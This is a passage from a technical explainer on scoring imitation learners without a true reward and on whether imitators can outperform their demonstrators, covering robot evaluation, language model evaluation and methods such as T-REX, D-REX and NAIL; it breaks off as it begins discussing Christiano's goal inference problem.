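With adequate inputs and a suitable class of rewards, a researcher can say that the imitator's regret to the expert is at most some number $\varepsilon$. To say that the imitator is good, they must add an assumption about the expert. If the expert's value is at least $\tau$, then

$$V(\hat\pi) \ge \tau - \varepsilon$$

Demonstrations can help make $\varepsilon$ small, but they contain no information about $\tau$. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the expert performs satisfactorily. Foster and colleagues' bound doesn't need this assumption, so it also applies when the expert performs badly, such as when an imitator closely copies a terrible driver.

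Assuming that the expert is optimal gives a different kind of guarantee, that the imitator's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Even the best possible return may not be good enough. If the only way across the room is over the rug, that return is −12, and the owner might prefer that the robot stay where it is.

Evidence about $\tau$, such as a driver's accident record or an inspection of the rug, has to come from outside the demonstrations. It measures part of the true reward, but usually only for the expert and under the conditions in which the expert worked. To score the imitator, researchers need a proxy metric and have to show that it tracks the true return.

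## How are imitation learners scored when no reward is available?

In most published experiments, a reward is available after all, because the researchers grade the finished policy with a simulated task's hidden reward. According to *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024), reward-based metrics are the most common way to score an imitator. One of them rescales the average return so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1:

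$$\text{performance} = \frac{V(\hat\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{random}})}{V(\pi_E) - V(\pi_{\text{random}})}$$

In the rug example, a robot that picks its route at random averages −8, and expert B averages −4.8. A robot that goes round eight times out of ten averages −5.6, so it scores 0.75. One that always goes round scores 1.25.

Checking the true reward does no harm if researchers do it only once, at the end, but they usually check it earlier too. Every method has hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that someone has to fix before training. Researchers commonly train many versions with different settings and keep the one with the highest return. An engineer who has only demonstrations can't choose settings this way.

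### Choosing settings without the reward

*Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021) measured how much this practice matters. The study tested behaviour cloning, adversarial imitation in the style of GAIL, and Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL), which uses reinforcement learning to move the learner's state-action pairs closer to the expert's. Of the nine simulated tasks, five involved walking or running robots and four came from the Adroit collection, in which a robot hand has to turn a pen, move an object, open a door or hammer a nail. The learner got 11 demonstrations for each walking or running task and 20 for each Adroit task, with five more held out.

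For every method and task, they drew 100 random hyperparameter configurations and trained each with five random seeds, making 500 agents per method-task pair and 13,500 in all. To simulate an engineer who can try only 25 configurations, they took a random 25, picked the policy that did best on a given metric, and checked its true return. They repeated this 100 times for each metric.

| Proxy metric | What it measures | Must the policy run? | How well it worked for selection |
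|---|---|---|---|
| Action error | Squared difference between the policy's actions and the expert's, in the expert's states | No | Worse than state divergence, but reached at least 75% of the expert's score in some cases |
| State divergence | Distance between the states the policy reaches and those in the demonstrations | Yes | Best for all three methods |
| Random network distillation | How unfamiliar the policy's states are, given the demonstrations | Yes | Good on the walking tasks, poor on Adroit |
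| Learned return | The return under the reward that the method itself inferred | Yes | Usually worse than action error |

State divergence here is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. Suppose that halfway through an episode the rug robot is either on the rug or at a corner 2 metres away. Expert B is at the corner 90% of the time and an imitator 80% of the time. A tenth of the imitator's positions would have to move 2 metres to match the expert's, so the distance is 0.2 metres. It does not depend on the reward for being on the rug.

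Random network distillation uses two neural networks with random starting weights. One stays fixed, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on the expert's data. The second network predicts well only near that data, so large errors on states the imitator visits suggest that the imitator has gone somewhere the expert didn't. But the metric doesn't penalise an imitator for omitting some of the expert's behaviour. On data set B, a robot that always crosses the rug would pass, because expert B sometimes crossed it too.

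Learned return did badly for adversarial imitation, probably because the reward changes during training and two runs therefore don't share a scale.

State divergence did better than action error, probably because measuring it involves running the policy. Comparing states would expose the car that brakes only when its dashboard light is on, even though its action error is low. Action error also favours cloning, even when another method would do better, because cloning minimises nearly the same quantity.

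When Hussenot and colleagues selected each method's settings by the true return, all three methods matched or beat the expert on almost every task. Selecting both the method and its settings by state divergence still gave average returns close to the expert's. On Adroit, however, the individual methods did much worse with the proxies than with the true return. Results tuned on the true return can therefore considerably overstate how well a method would perform for a user who has no reward.

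Some of the clones outscored the expert. On the hammer task, cloning scored 1.24 when its settings were chosen by return, compared with 1 for the expert. Hussenot and colleagues attribute such results to the selection process. The rug example shows how this can happen. Suppose three clones of expert B go round the rug 80%, 90% and 95% of the time because of chance differences in training. Their true returns are −5.6, −4.8 and −4.4. Selecting by return picks the last one, while any measure of closeness to the expert picks the second. Selecting by return therefore adds information about the reward that the demonstrations didn't contain.

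An engineer might instead tune the settings on a similar task that has a reward and reuse them. This worked fairly well for cloning and less reliably for the other methods. Adversarial imitation tuned on the one-legged Hopper scored 1.19 there but 0.12 on the four-legged Ant and 0.08 on opening a door. Cloning with settings from Hopper scored 0.77 on Ant and 1.01 on the door task. Transferred settings did worse than settings chosen by state divergence on the task itself, even when they were tuned on all the other tasks in a group.

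State divergence also has weaknesses. It requires choosing how to measure the distance between two states. Hussenot and colleagues rescaled every coordinate to have the same spread, so if contact with the rug is one coordinate among fifty, an imitator can cross the rug much more often with little change in the distance. The experts in the study were competent, and with a bad expert the metric would help select a faithful copy of bad behaviour. The study leaves suboptimal demonstrations, hidden parts of the state and camera images as open problems.

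Later work has looked for better proxies. In *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024), a surrogate reward picked better policies for similar simulated robots than either the policy's training loss or a Wasserstein distance did. Both studies could compare proxies only because the researchers had access to the true reward. Anyone who uses one of these metrics on a new task is assuming that it still tracks the return.

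### Validation loss and real robots

Running a real robot takes time, and somebody has to reset the scene after every attempt. Scoring policies without running them, on demonstrations held out from training, would save a lot of work. The usual score is the validation loss, which is the training loss calculated on those held-out demonstrations.

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), the study behind the robomimic benchmark, found evidence against relying on validation loss. It compared checkpoints, which are copies of a policy saved at different points in training. On a task called Square, the best checkpoint succeeded 80.7% of the time, while the one with the lowest validation loss succeeded 2.7% of the time. On Transport, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. More validation data didn't help, and in many runs the validation loss and the success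 rate rose together.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, offers an explanation for part of this. He trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket, using a low-cost arm. He then compared the action errors of 82 checkpoints on 25 held-out demonstrations with the results of 930 real attempts. Within each kind of policy, checkpoints with lower action error succeeded more often, but this relation was no stronger than the number of demonstrations alone would predict. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, action error had no detectable relation to success.

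Across kinds of policy, ranking by action error reversed the ranking by success. A Diffusion Policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, had the lowest action error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. Part of the reversal comes from measuring error over 24 steps for this policy and 100 steps for another, since errors grow as policies predict further ahead. But in 96% of the Diffusion Policy's attempts, the arm never left its resting position.

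Held-out demonstrations can't reveal that a policy will fail to start moving the arm, because the human operator always moved it eventually. Staying still even improves the validation score slightly, since each recording began with a short pause in which that was the correct action. When Cowling cut these pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, although the validation numbers did not suggest any improvement. With a different policy, SmolVLA, checkpoints with lower action error succeeded much more often in the attempts where the arm did start (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 would be perfect).

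A second problem with the loss of denoising policies is that it measures how well the network repairs a deliberately corrupted action, averaged over every level of corruption, and the robot never carries out most of those repairs. In Cowling's runs, this loss rose two- to fivefold on held-out data during training, while the error of the actions the policy output stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have meant stopping at the first checkpoint.

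The exact correlations come from one task in one laboratory, so they may not hold elsewhere. The explanation for the arm that never starts applies more widely, because recordings of successful behaviour rarely contain the failures that only the imitator makes.

### Scoring recordings more cleverly

Action error treats all mistakes alike, but a robot can recover from some of them and not from others. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, try to allow for this while still using only recordings. At each step, their method looks up similar moments in a set of successful trajectories and measures how much the actions there differ from each other. That gives a threshold. A policy whose action differs from the recorded one by less than the threshold gets a full score of 1. With a single group of actions and a deviation $\delta$ above the threshold $\eta$, the step scores

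$$p_t = e^{-(\delta/\eta - 1)}$$

The method then multiplies the step scores as the trajectory proceeds and averages the running product. A mistake lowers the running product from that step on, so earlier mistakes reduce the final score more. Suppose a policy gets one action wrong by twice the threshold in a 100-step trajectory, so that this step scores 0.37. The trajectory scores 0.43 if the mistake comes at step 11 and 0.94 if it comes at step 91. A plain average of the step scores would be 0.99 in both cases.

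In simulation, Kim and colleagues ranked 12 checkpoints from each training run on eight tasks. Their rankings had an average rank correlation with success of 0.83 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.92), compared with 0.52 for validation loss (0.01 to 0.93) and −0.22 for action error (−0.62 to 0.20). They then tested two kinds of policy on three real-robot tasks, with 10 checkpoints per policy and task and 30 attempts per checkpoint, or 1,800 attempts in total. Their rankings agreed with success for both kinds. Ranking by validation loss put the checkpoints in roughly reverse order for one kind and worked moderately well for the other, so always reversing that ranking wouldn't give a reliable one.

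Another experiment compared two ways of disturbing a trained policy that changed its average action error by the same amount. Small disturbances everywhere lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points and the new score by 1%. Larger disturbances when the robot lines up a lid with its box lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points and the new score by 53%.

These results are good, but they come from the method's own designers, who adjusted the score's settings for each task. Sharing the settings across tasks lowered the average correlation in simulation from 0.80 to 0.69. An engineer who chose the settings by checking them against success rates would need the same information the score is supposed to replace. Nor can an engineer tell from similar moments in successful recordings whether this particular policy would recover from a mistake. Kim and colleagues present the score as a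 way to shortlist checkpoints, which still have to run on the robot.

### How many attempts are enough?

Running the policy only a few times gives an imprecise estimate of its success rate. If a robot succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts, the standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 24% to 76%. With 25 successes in 50 attempts, the interval is still about 37% to 63%.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, note that robot studies often allow only 10 to 60 attempts per setting. Running ten attempts, checking the results with an ordinary statistical test and running ten more if they aren't clear produces too many false discoveries, because each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. Their sequential test, STEP, lets the evaluator check the results after each pair of attempts. The evaluator fixes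 a maximum number of attempts and an acceptable false-positive rate in advance, and the test spreads that rate over all the possible stopping points.

In one experiment, a two-armed robot folded a towel. A checkpoint from early in training succeeded 56% of the time and a later one 92%, over 50 attempts each. With STEP, the comparison could have ended after 19 to 23 attempts per policy, depending on the maximum number of attempts chosen in advance. Validation error was also lower for the later checkpoint, but only by 16%, which doesn't show how much better that policy was at the task. Policies with closer success rates took far more attempts to compare. Two published policies put a carrot on a plate 68% and 76% of the time, and 100 attempts with each weren't enough to distinguish them.

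A follow-up extends the idea to scores between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a task that the robot completed. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a running measure of evidence $X$ that a new policy is better than an old one. It starts at 1, and after each pair of attempts with scores $r_1$ (new) and $r_0$ (old) it becomes

$$X_{n+1} = \big(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\big)\,X_n$$

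where $\xi$, between 0 and 1, sets how boldly the test bets on a difference. If the new policy is no better, the multiplier is at most 1 on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that $X$ ever reaches 20 to one in twenty. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as it gets there and accept a 5% risk of error. With $\xi = 0.5$, each pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the evidence by 1.5, so eight such pairs in a row are enough. The actual method adjusts $\xi$ as results come in.

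Both tests assume that the attempts are independent and that conditions stay the same, which is hard to ensure with real objects. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) took unusual care over this when testing whether training one policy on demonstrations of many tasks makes it easier to teach new ones. The study included 1,800 real attempts, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, compared with 200 for each in simulation. In the real tests, evaluators didn't know which policy was controlling the robot. They ran all the policies in random order on each arrangement of objects, and rebuilt the scene each time by matching the camera view to a reference picture.

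On average across tasks, policies trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on the target task outperformed policies trained on the target task alone, but there were exceptions. In a simulated task that required turning a cup upside down, a fine-tuned policy didn't move from its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts. The reported uncertainty estimates apply to individual checkpoints and don't include the variation from training the same policy again.

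### A success criterion is a small reward function

In all these studies, someone decided what counts as success. Snyder and colleagues express this decision as a reward of 1 for reaching a successful final state and 0 otherwise, so a policy's success rate is its expected return. The evaluator has still specified a reward, though not the whole true reward, and that reward ignores everything the definition of success leaves out.

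Suppose someone scores the rug robot on whether it reaches the other side within 5 steps. Crossing the rug and going round it both succeed every time, so this criterion doesn't distinguish a good robot from a bad one. With a limit of 3 steps, always crossing scores 100% and expert A scores 0%. A time limit had a similar but milder effect in the Toyota study. Policies turned a mug the right way up more often on the real robot than in simulation, where one would expect the task to be easier. The simulator stopped each attempt after a fixed time, while a person decided when to stop the real robot. When the team applied the simulator's limit to the real recordings, the success rate fell to a similarly low level.

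A single success-or-failure label also gives a robot that almost finishes the same score as one that does nothing. The Toyota team therefore wrote a list of milestones for each task, such as grasping the apple, and gave equal credit for each one. Human evaluators filled in the lists. When other people checked about 27% of the nearly 2,700 attempts, they disagreed with 2.3% of the success labels and 6.3% of the answers to individual questions.

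Giving partial credit for milestones reduced the number of attempts needed to compare policies. When Snyder and colleagues reanalysed five of the team's real-robot comparisons, scoring by yes-or-no success required 376 of the 500 recorded attempts, while scoring by milestones required 286. On an apple-slicing task, 29 attempts per policy were enough to separate the policies by milestones, while 50 were not enough to separate them by success.

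Scoring milestones gives a quicker answer than counting completed tasks, but it measures something different. Suppose a task has eight equally weighted milestones. A robot that always completes seven and never finishes averages 0.875. A robot that finishes six times in ten and otherwise does nothing averages 0.6, even though it is the only one that ever completes the task. The value of partial completion, such as a partly sliced apple, depends on what the owner wanted, and equal weights are a guess about that.

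Success rates also depend on how hard the evaluators make the task. The Toyota team aimed for tasks on which policies would succeed about half the time, because differences between policies are easiest to see at that rate, and they put more weight on comparisons than on absolute rates. A buyer can't judge from a 50% success rate in such a test whether the robot would be useful in a kitchen.

People can compare robot policies directly instead of scoring them against a fixed criterion. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators chose their own tasks and surroundings and ran two policies without knowing which was which. More than 600 of these paired tests produced a ranking of seven general-purpose policies. *RoboColosseum* (2026), which describes a newer evaluation system, reports that this ranking agreed better with an exhaustive reference ranking than conventional testing at a single site did. It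 also notes that all the RoboArena tests used one type of robot, and that letting evaluators choose their own tasks makes it hard to study one factor at a time.

People can notice a scratched table even if nobody listed scratches beforehand, while a checklist would miss it. But using their preferences in place of the missing criterion makes the result depend on what they happened to notice and care about. Preferences also give only a ranking, so if all seven robots in a comparison are poor, the least bad one still comes first.

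### Fine-tuned language models

A language model is much easier to run than a robot, so almost all the difficulty is in judging what the model writes. The three usual approaches are to measure the likelihood it assigns to held-out text, ask people which outputs they prefer, and check its answers automatically.

Held-out likelihood is the validation loss of supervised fine-tuning. This loss equals the model's divergence from the demonstrators' answers plus a constant that is the same for every model, so a model with a lower loss is closer to the demonstrators but doesn't necessarily give better answers. In the earlier case, half the demonstrators repeat a misconception and half give the correct answer. A model that copies this split has a loss of 0.69, while one that answers correctly 99% of the time has a loss of 2.31. Held-out likelihood therefore ranks the accurate model below the one that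 is wrong half the time.

The loss also scores the model's word predictions only after text the demonstrators wrote, never after text the model wrote. The model that writes notes on wrist injuries without seeing an X-ray has a perfect held-out likelihood. As with the arm that never starts, the failure appears only when the model runs on its own output.

Preference evaluations judge the text a model generates. In Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models, and the Bradley–Terry model converts the results into scores that rank them. These scores are only relative, so they don't show whether any of the models is good enough to use.

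The preferences also depend on who is judging and what they can see. A patient without an X-ray might well prefer a confident diagnosis to a note saying that the wrist could be broken. In several of the experiments on learned rewards, GPT-4 is the judge, so the win rate measures GPT-4's preferences and can substitute for human judgement only to the extent that GPT-4 agrees with people.

Automatic checks compare the final answer with a known one or run a test on it. They are easy to run and consistent, and they can catch errors that many people make. A check for the correct answer would rank the 99% model above the one that copied the misconception. But each check covers only part of what people want from an answer, and a developer has to choose which checks to use. Zeng and colleagues' dialogue model improved on average but got worse at general knowledge, so someone who cared mainly about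 general knowledge would have preferred the earlier version.

Suppose a developer checks whether the wrist notes recommend the right treatment. The model that guesses between a cast and rest passes half the time. A more careful model that always asks for an X-ray first never passes, although a hospital would much rather have it. The developer can fix this by giving partial credit for asking, and the careful model then scores higher if the credit is more than half a point. To set the credit, the developer has to decide how bad a wrong treatment is compared with a delay, which can't be learned from the doctors' notes.

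## Can an imitator be shown to do better than its demonstrators?

Some of the clones in Hussenot and colleagues' study outscored their experts, but only when the researchers used the true return to select them. Someone who has only demonstrations can't show that an imitator has improved on its expert without making an assumption beyond those demonstrations.

The difference in value between an imitator $\pi$ and the expert is

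$$V_R(\pi) - V_R(\pi_E) = \sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big)R(s,a)$$

Replacing $R$ with $-R$ reverses the sign of the sum, so for every reward under which the imitator beats the expert, there is another under which it loses by the same amount. In the rug example, a robot that always goes around the rug beats expert B only if the penalty $p$ for crossing is above 2.

Assuming that the expert is optimal would rule out many possible rewards, but then the learner could not do better than the expert. To improve on the expert, the learner needs a reason to think that the expert fell short and some idea of how.

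### Treating rare choices as slips

One option is to assume that the expert's rare actions are mistakes. The learner then always takes the expert's most common action in each situation. On data set B, this removes the crossings, so the robot gets a return of −4, compared with the expert's −4.8.

The same filtering can also remove good decisions. In the earlier case where the expert crosses only on days when the rug is away for cleaning, the expert averages −3.8, so the filtered robot's −4 is worse. If the robot can see whether the rug is there, filtering no longer removes these decisions, since crossing is the most common choice when the rug is away.

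Filtering also fails when the expert makes the mistake more than half the time. An expert who crosses the rug six times in ten gets an average return of −8.8, but a robot that copies the majority choice crosses it every time and gets −12.

Language models usually do this filtering by sampling at a low temperature. A temperature $\tau$ changes the probability of each action to

$$\pi_\tau(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)^{1/\tau}}$$

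At $\tau=1$ nothing changes. At $\tau=0.5$, a clone of expert B goes round 98.8% of the time instead of 90%, and this share approaches 100% as $\tau$ approaches 0.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied when this filtering lets a model beat every expert in its training data, which they call transcendence. In their theory, several experts label the same situations, and a learner with unlimited data reproduces the average of their choices. The average reward of a group can't exceed that of its best member, so plain imitation never beats the best expert. A low temperature does so exactly when the experts' most common choice earns a higher average reward than the best expert.

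They prove that this happens for a single expert who is right except for uniformly random errors. It also happens when each expert is good at one kind of situation and guesses in the others. Suppose there are three experts and three equally common kinds of situation, with two options in each. Each expert is always right in a different kind and right half the time in the other two, so each is right 67% of the time overall. Averaged across the experts, the correct option has a two-thirds probability in every situation, so a learner that picks the most common option is always right. This works because the experts don't share the same mistakes.

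To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on human chess games from the website Lichess, limiting each model to games by players below a certain rating. The transcripts contained the moves and results but not the players' ratings or the board positions. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

At a temperature of 0.001, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 raised the chance of winning from a position by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the explanation that lowering the temperature mainly removes occasional blunders.

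Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. The moves in the 1500 data were less varied, which fits this explanation, but that comparison covers only common positions, mostly near the start of the game, and three models are too few to establish the cause. They also say that their results don't show a model finding solutions that a human expert couldn't. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the effect seen in these chess models skill denoising, and distinguish it from two other ways to outperform the experts, skill selection and skill generalisation.

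Chess has a score that can confirm the improvement afterwards. Without a score, a low temperature would still make the model's play more consistent, but nobody could check whether the moves it removed were blunders.

### Competing with the expert behind the noise

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, make the assumption about mistakes explicit. They suppose that there is a clean expert $\pi_E$, but that the learner only has access to

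$$\tilde\pi_E(a\mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi_E(a\mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a\mid s)$$

At each step, the action comes from a noise distribution $\nu$ with probability $\eta$, and otherwise from the clean expert. The learner should do as well as the clean expert, not just the noisy demonstrator.

Suppose first that the learner knows both $\eta$ and $\nu$. A natural form of cloning then looks for a policy that would make the recordings most probable after the same noise had corrupted it. With $n$ recorded trajectories, its squared Hellinger distance from the clean expert is at most of the order of

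$$(1+\eta\kappa)\,(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}\;\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The number $\kappa$ is an upper bound on the ratio of an action's probability under the noise to its probability under the policies, for actions the policies use. For deterministic policies, $\kappa$ is 1.

The factor $(1-\eta)^{-H}$ grows exponentially with the horizon. For example, in a task where one slip takes the expert off course permanently and 5% of actions are noise, about one recording in 170 stays on course for 100 steps, and about one in 800 million for 400 steps. The other recordings contain little information about what the clean expert would do late in the task. Sriraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method that uses only recordings can avoid exponential growth, even with a deterministic expert and known noise. When $\eta$ is well below $1/H$, most recordings contain no slips and the factor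 stays small.

Interaction helps because the learner controls where the episode goes. If it asks the noisy expert for a label in each state it reaches, a slip spoils one label and doesn't send the learner off course. The method they analyse, NAIL, starts with equal weights on all candidate policies. In each round it runs a mixture of them, gets the expert's labels, and gives more weight to the policies that make those labels more probable once the noise is taken into account. To reach an expected squared distance of $\varepsilon$, it needs a number of rounds of order

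$$\frac{H^2\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2(1-\eta)^2}$$

This is polynomial in the horizon and within a factor of about $H$ of the best possible. Keeping a weight for every candidate policy is impractical for a neural network, so the experiments use gradient descent on a related loss.

In practice, nobody is likely to know $\eta$ and $\nu$. For this case Sriraman and colleagues assume that the clean expert is deterministic, that the noise never gives any single action a probability above $\rho$, and that $\eta$ is at most some $\alpha$ with $\alpha(1+\rho)<1$. The number of rounds then doesn't depend on the horizon at all:

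$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon\,\big(1-\alpha(1+\rho)\big)^2}$$

The condition on $\alpha$ ensures that the right action is also the most common one. The clean expert's action has probability at least $1-\eta$, and any other action has at most $\eta\rho$. In data set B, the clean expert might always go round, with noise making it cross one time in ten, or always cross, with noise making it go round nine times in ten. Both explanations produce the same recordings, so only the condition excludes the second.

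The guarantee also covers only the imitator's distance from the clean expert. If the expert crosses only when the rug is away, but the recordings don't show whether the rug is there, the expert's good judgement counts as noise in this model. A perfect copy of the clean expert would then do worse than the demonstrator. An engineer therefore still has to assume that the noise lowers the return.

Sriraman and colleagues tested practical versions of NAIL against supervised fine-tuning and standard on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores the student's own outputs. NAIL differs from standard distillation mainly in that the student always writes its most likely next token during training instead of sampling one. In the first task, a small model had to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write out the intermediate steps. With a clean expert, most methods succeeded and fine-tuning learned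 fastest. A noisy expert had a 20% chance of making an error at each token and wrote only noise after its first error. With this expert, both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while the other methods learned nothing after more than a million interactions.

In the second task, a Gemma model with 270 million parameters learned to solve school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using a Gemma model with one billion parameters as its teacher. At a temperature of 1, the teacher answered 59.89% of the problems correctly, and every interactive method clearly beat fine-tuning. At a temperature of 4, the teacher answered 0% correctly, but one version of NAIL still learned to solve some problems, while fine-tuning and standard distillation stayed at 0%.

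A student can therefore learn from a teacher whose sampled answers are all wrong. This works in the experiment because raising the temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities without changing their order, so the most likely next token at every point in the text is the same as before. If a teacher had a wrong method for fractions, the error would be in its most likely tokens, and this kind of filtering would keep it.

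### Ranking the demonstrations

An engineer who doesn't want to assume that rare choices are mistakes can ask someone which demonstrations are better. On data set B, a single judgement that a detour is better than a crossing implies that $p$ is above 2. This shows that always going round beats expert B, without the engineer having to estimate the size of the penalty.

Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019), learns a reward from such judgements. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and training adjusts it until the higher-ranked trajectory in each pair tends to have the higher total reward. The loss again uses the Bradley–Terry model, applied to short clips cut from the trajectories so that a few demonstrations give thousands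 of pairs. Reinforcement learning then optimises the learned reward. If three demonstrations show a robot running 1, 2 and 3 metres, ranked from worst to best in that order, the network may learn to reward distance, and the trained robot may run 10 metres. This assumes that whatever made the third run better than the second keeps making runs better beyond the demonstrated range.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games with 12 ranked demonstrations for each, taken from an agent at different stages of its training. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the games.

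| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 |

The rankings in this experiment came from the true scores, so the learner got some information about the true reward. The table also gives the best of three training runs, chosen by true score, which would be impossible if the true reward were unknown. Paid workers who ranked videos of the same demonstrations agreed with the true order on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. With their rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In most tests on simulated robots, ranking an agent's later trajectories above its earlier ones worked about as well as using true rankings.

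A high score doesn't always mean the learned reward is right. In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted the true score poorly. The agent scored by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), which produces rankings without a judge. D-REX clones the demonstrator and makes the clone act at random for some fraction of its steps. It ranks trajectories with less noise above those with more, and gives these rankings to T-REX. A clone of expert B crosses the rug 10% of the time without noise and 50% of the time when it acts completely at random. Crossings are therefore more common in lower-ranked trajectories, so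 the learned reward penalises them, and the trained robot always goes round the rug.

D-REX works only if noise makes the demonstrator worse. For the expert who crosses six times in ten, acting at random reduces the crossings to five in ten and raises the return from −8.8 to −8. D-REX would therefore rank the trajectories in the wrong order and learn a reward that favors crossing. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also warns that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex tasks.

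In Brown and colleagues' tests, D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, by 77% on the one-legged Hopper and 418% on a running robot. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 against 14 for the best demonstration. These results, too, come from the best of three runs, selected by true score. GAIL, which only tries to match the demonstrations, scored higher than D-REX on Hopper, so beating the demonstrator on a benchmark doesn't by itself show that the rankings were responsible. Brown and colleagues also tested a simple alternative, a reward of 1 for every step the agent survives, and D-REX did better than this in every game except Pong.

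They also prove a condition that guarantees an improvement. Let the learned reward be a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1, and let it be wrong by at most $e$ in any state. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the feature totals of the trained policy and those of the best policy. The trained policy beats the demonstrator if

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_E) > d + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

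The left side is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 per state requires a shortfall of more than 2. A poor demonstrator is therefore easier to beat. The theorem gives a condition under which the method should work, but we can't use it to confirm that the method has worked, because nobody can measure the shortfall or $e$ without the true reward.

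### Knowing which features are good

People sometimes know whether a feature is good or bad but can't say how much it matters. For example, they know that collisions are bad and that, other things being equal, so is taking longer. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) shows that this knowledge can be enough for an imitator to outperform an expert.

They start from Abbeel and Ng's linear reward $w\cdot\phi(s)$, but write every feature so that more of it is better. The weights are then nonnegative, and they scale them to add up to 1. The learner looks for the mixture of policies $\psi$ that achieves

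$$v^* = \max_\psi\;\min_w\;\big[\,w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)\,\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the vector of expected feature totals. This is a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst compared with the expert. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game stays the same if the opponent has to choose first. The learner could then pick the best policy for the chosen weights, which is at least as good as the expert, so $v^*$ is never negative. It is positive when some policy has more of every feature than the expert, because then no choice of weights can favour the expert.

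In the rug example, the features are steps avoided and crossings avoided. Expert B gets $v^*=0$, because crossing less often always takes extra steps, and the weights might make either feature more important. Suppose an expert C also crosses one time in ten but wanders on its detours, taking 6 steps instead of 4. Expert C averages 5.6 steps and 0.1 crossings. Going straight round every time is better on both counts, with 4 steps and no crossings. Its return under the true reward is −4, compared with −6.6 for expert C, and the learner could identify it as better without knowing that reward.

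Their algorithm begins with equal weights. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares least well with the expert. It returns an equal mixture of all the policies it found. With enough demonstrations and rounds, the mixture satisfies

$$V(\psi) \ge V(\pi_E) + v^* - \varepsilon$$

The definition of $v^*$ doesn't include the true weights, so an engineer can estimate the guaranteed improvement from the demonstrations and a model of the environment. This answers the section's question better than the previous methods do, provided the features have the right signs and cover everything the true reward depends on.

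Syed and Schapire tested their algorithm in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm copied both the speed and the collisions, while Syed and Schapire's drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A second expert drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at medium speed and did neither.

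It also drove at medium speed, without collisions or leaving the road, when it had no demonstrations at all. So with the bad expert, the good driving came from the information about signs, and the demonstrations seem to have added little. If an engineer isn't sure of a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. If the engineer does this for every feature, any gain on a feature is a loss on its negative, $v^*$ falls to zero, and the algorithm goes back to copying the expert.

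### Which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes?

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that the difficulty would remain even with perfect data. In his "easy goal inference problem", the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of the person's behaviour.

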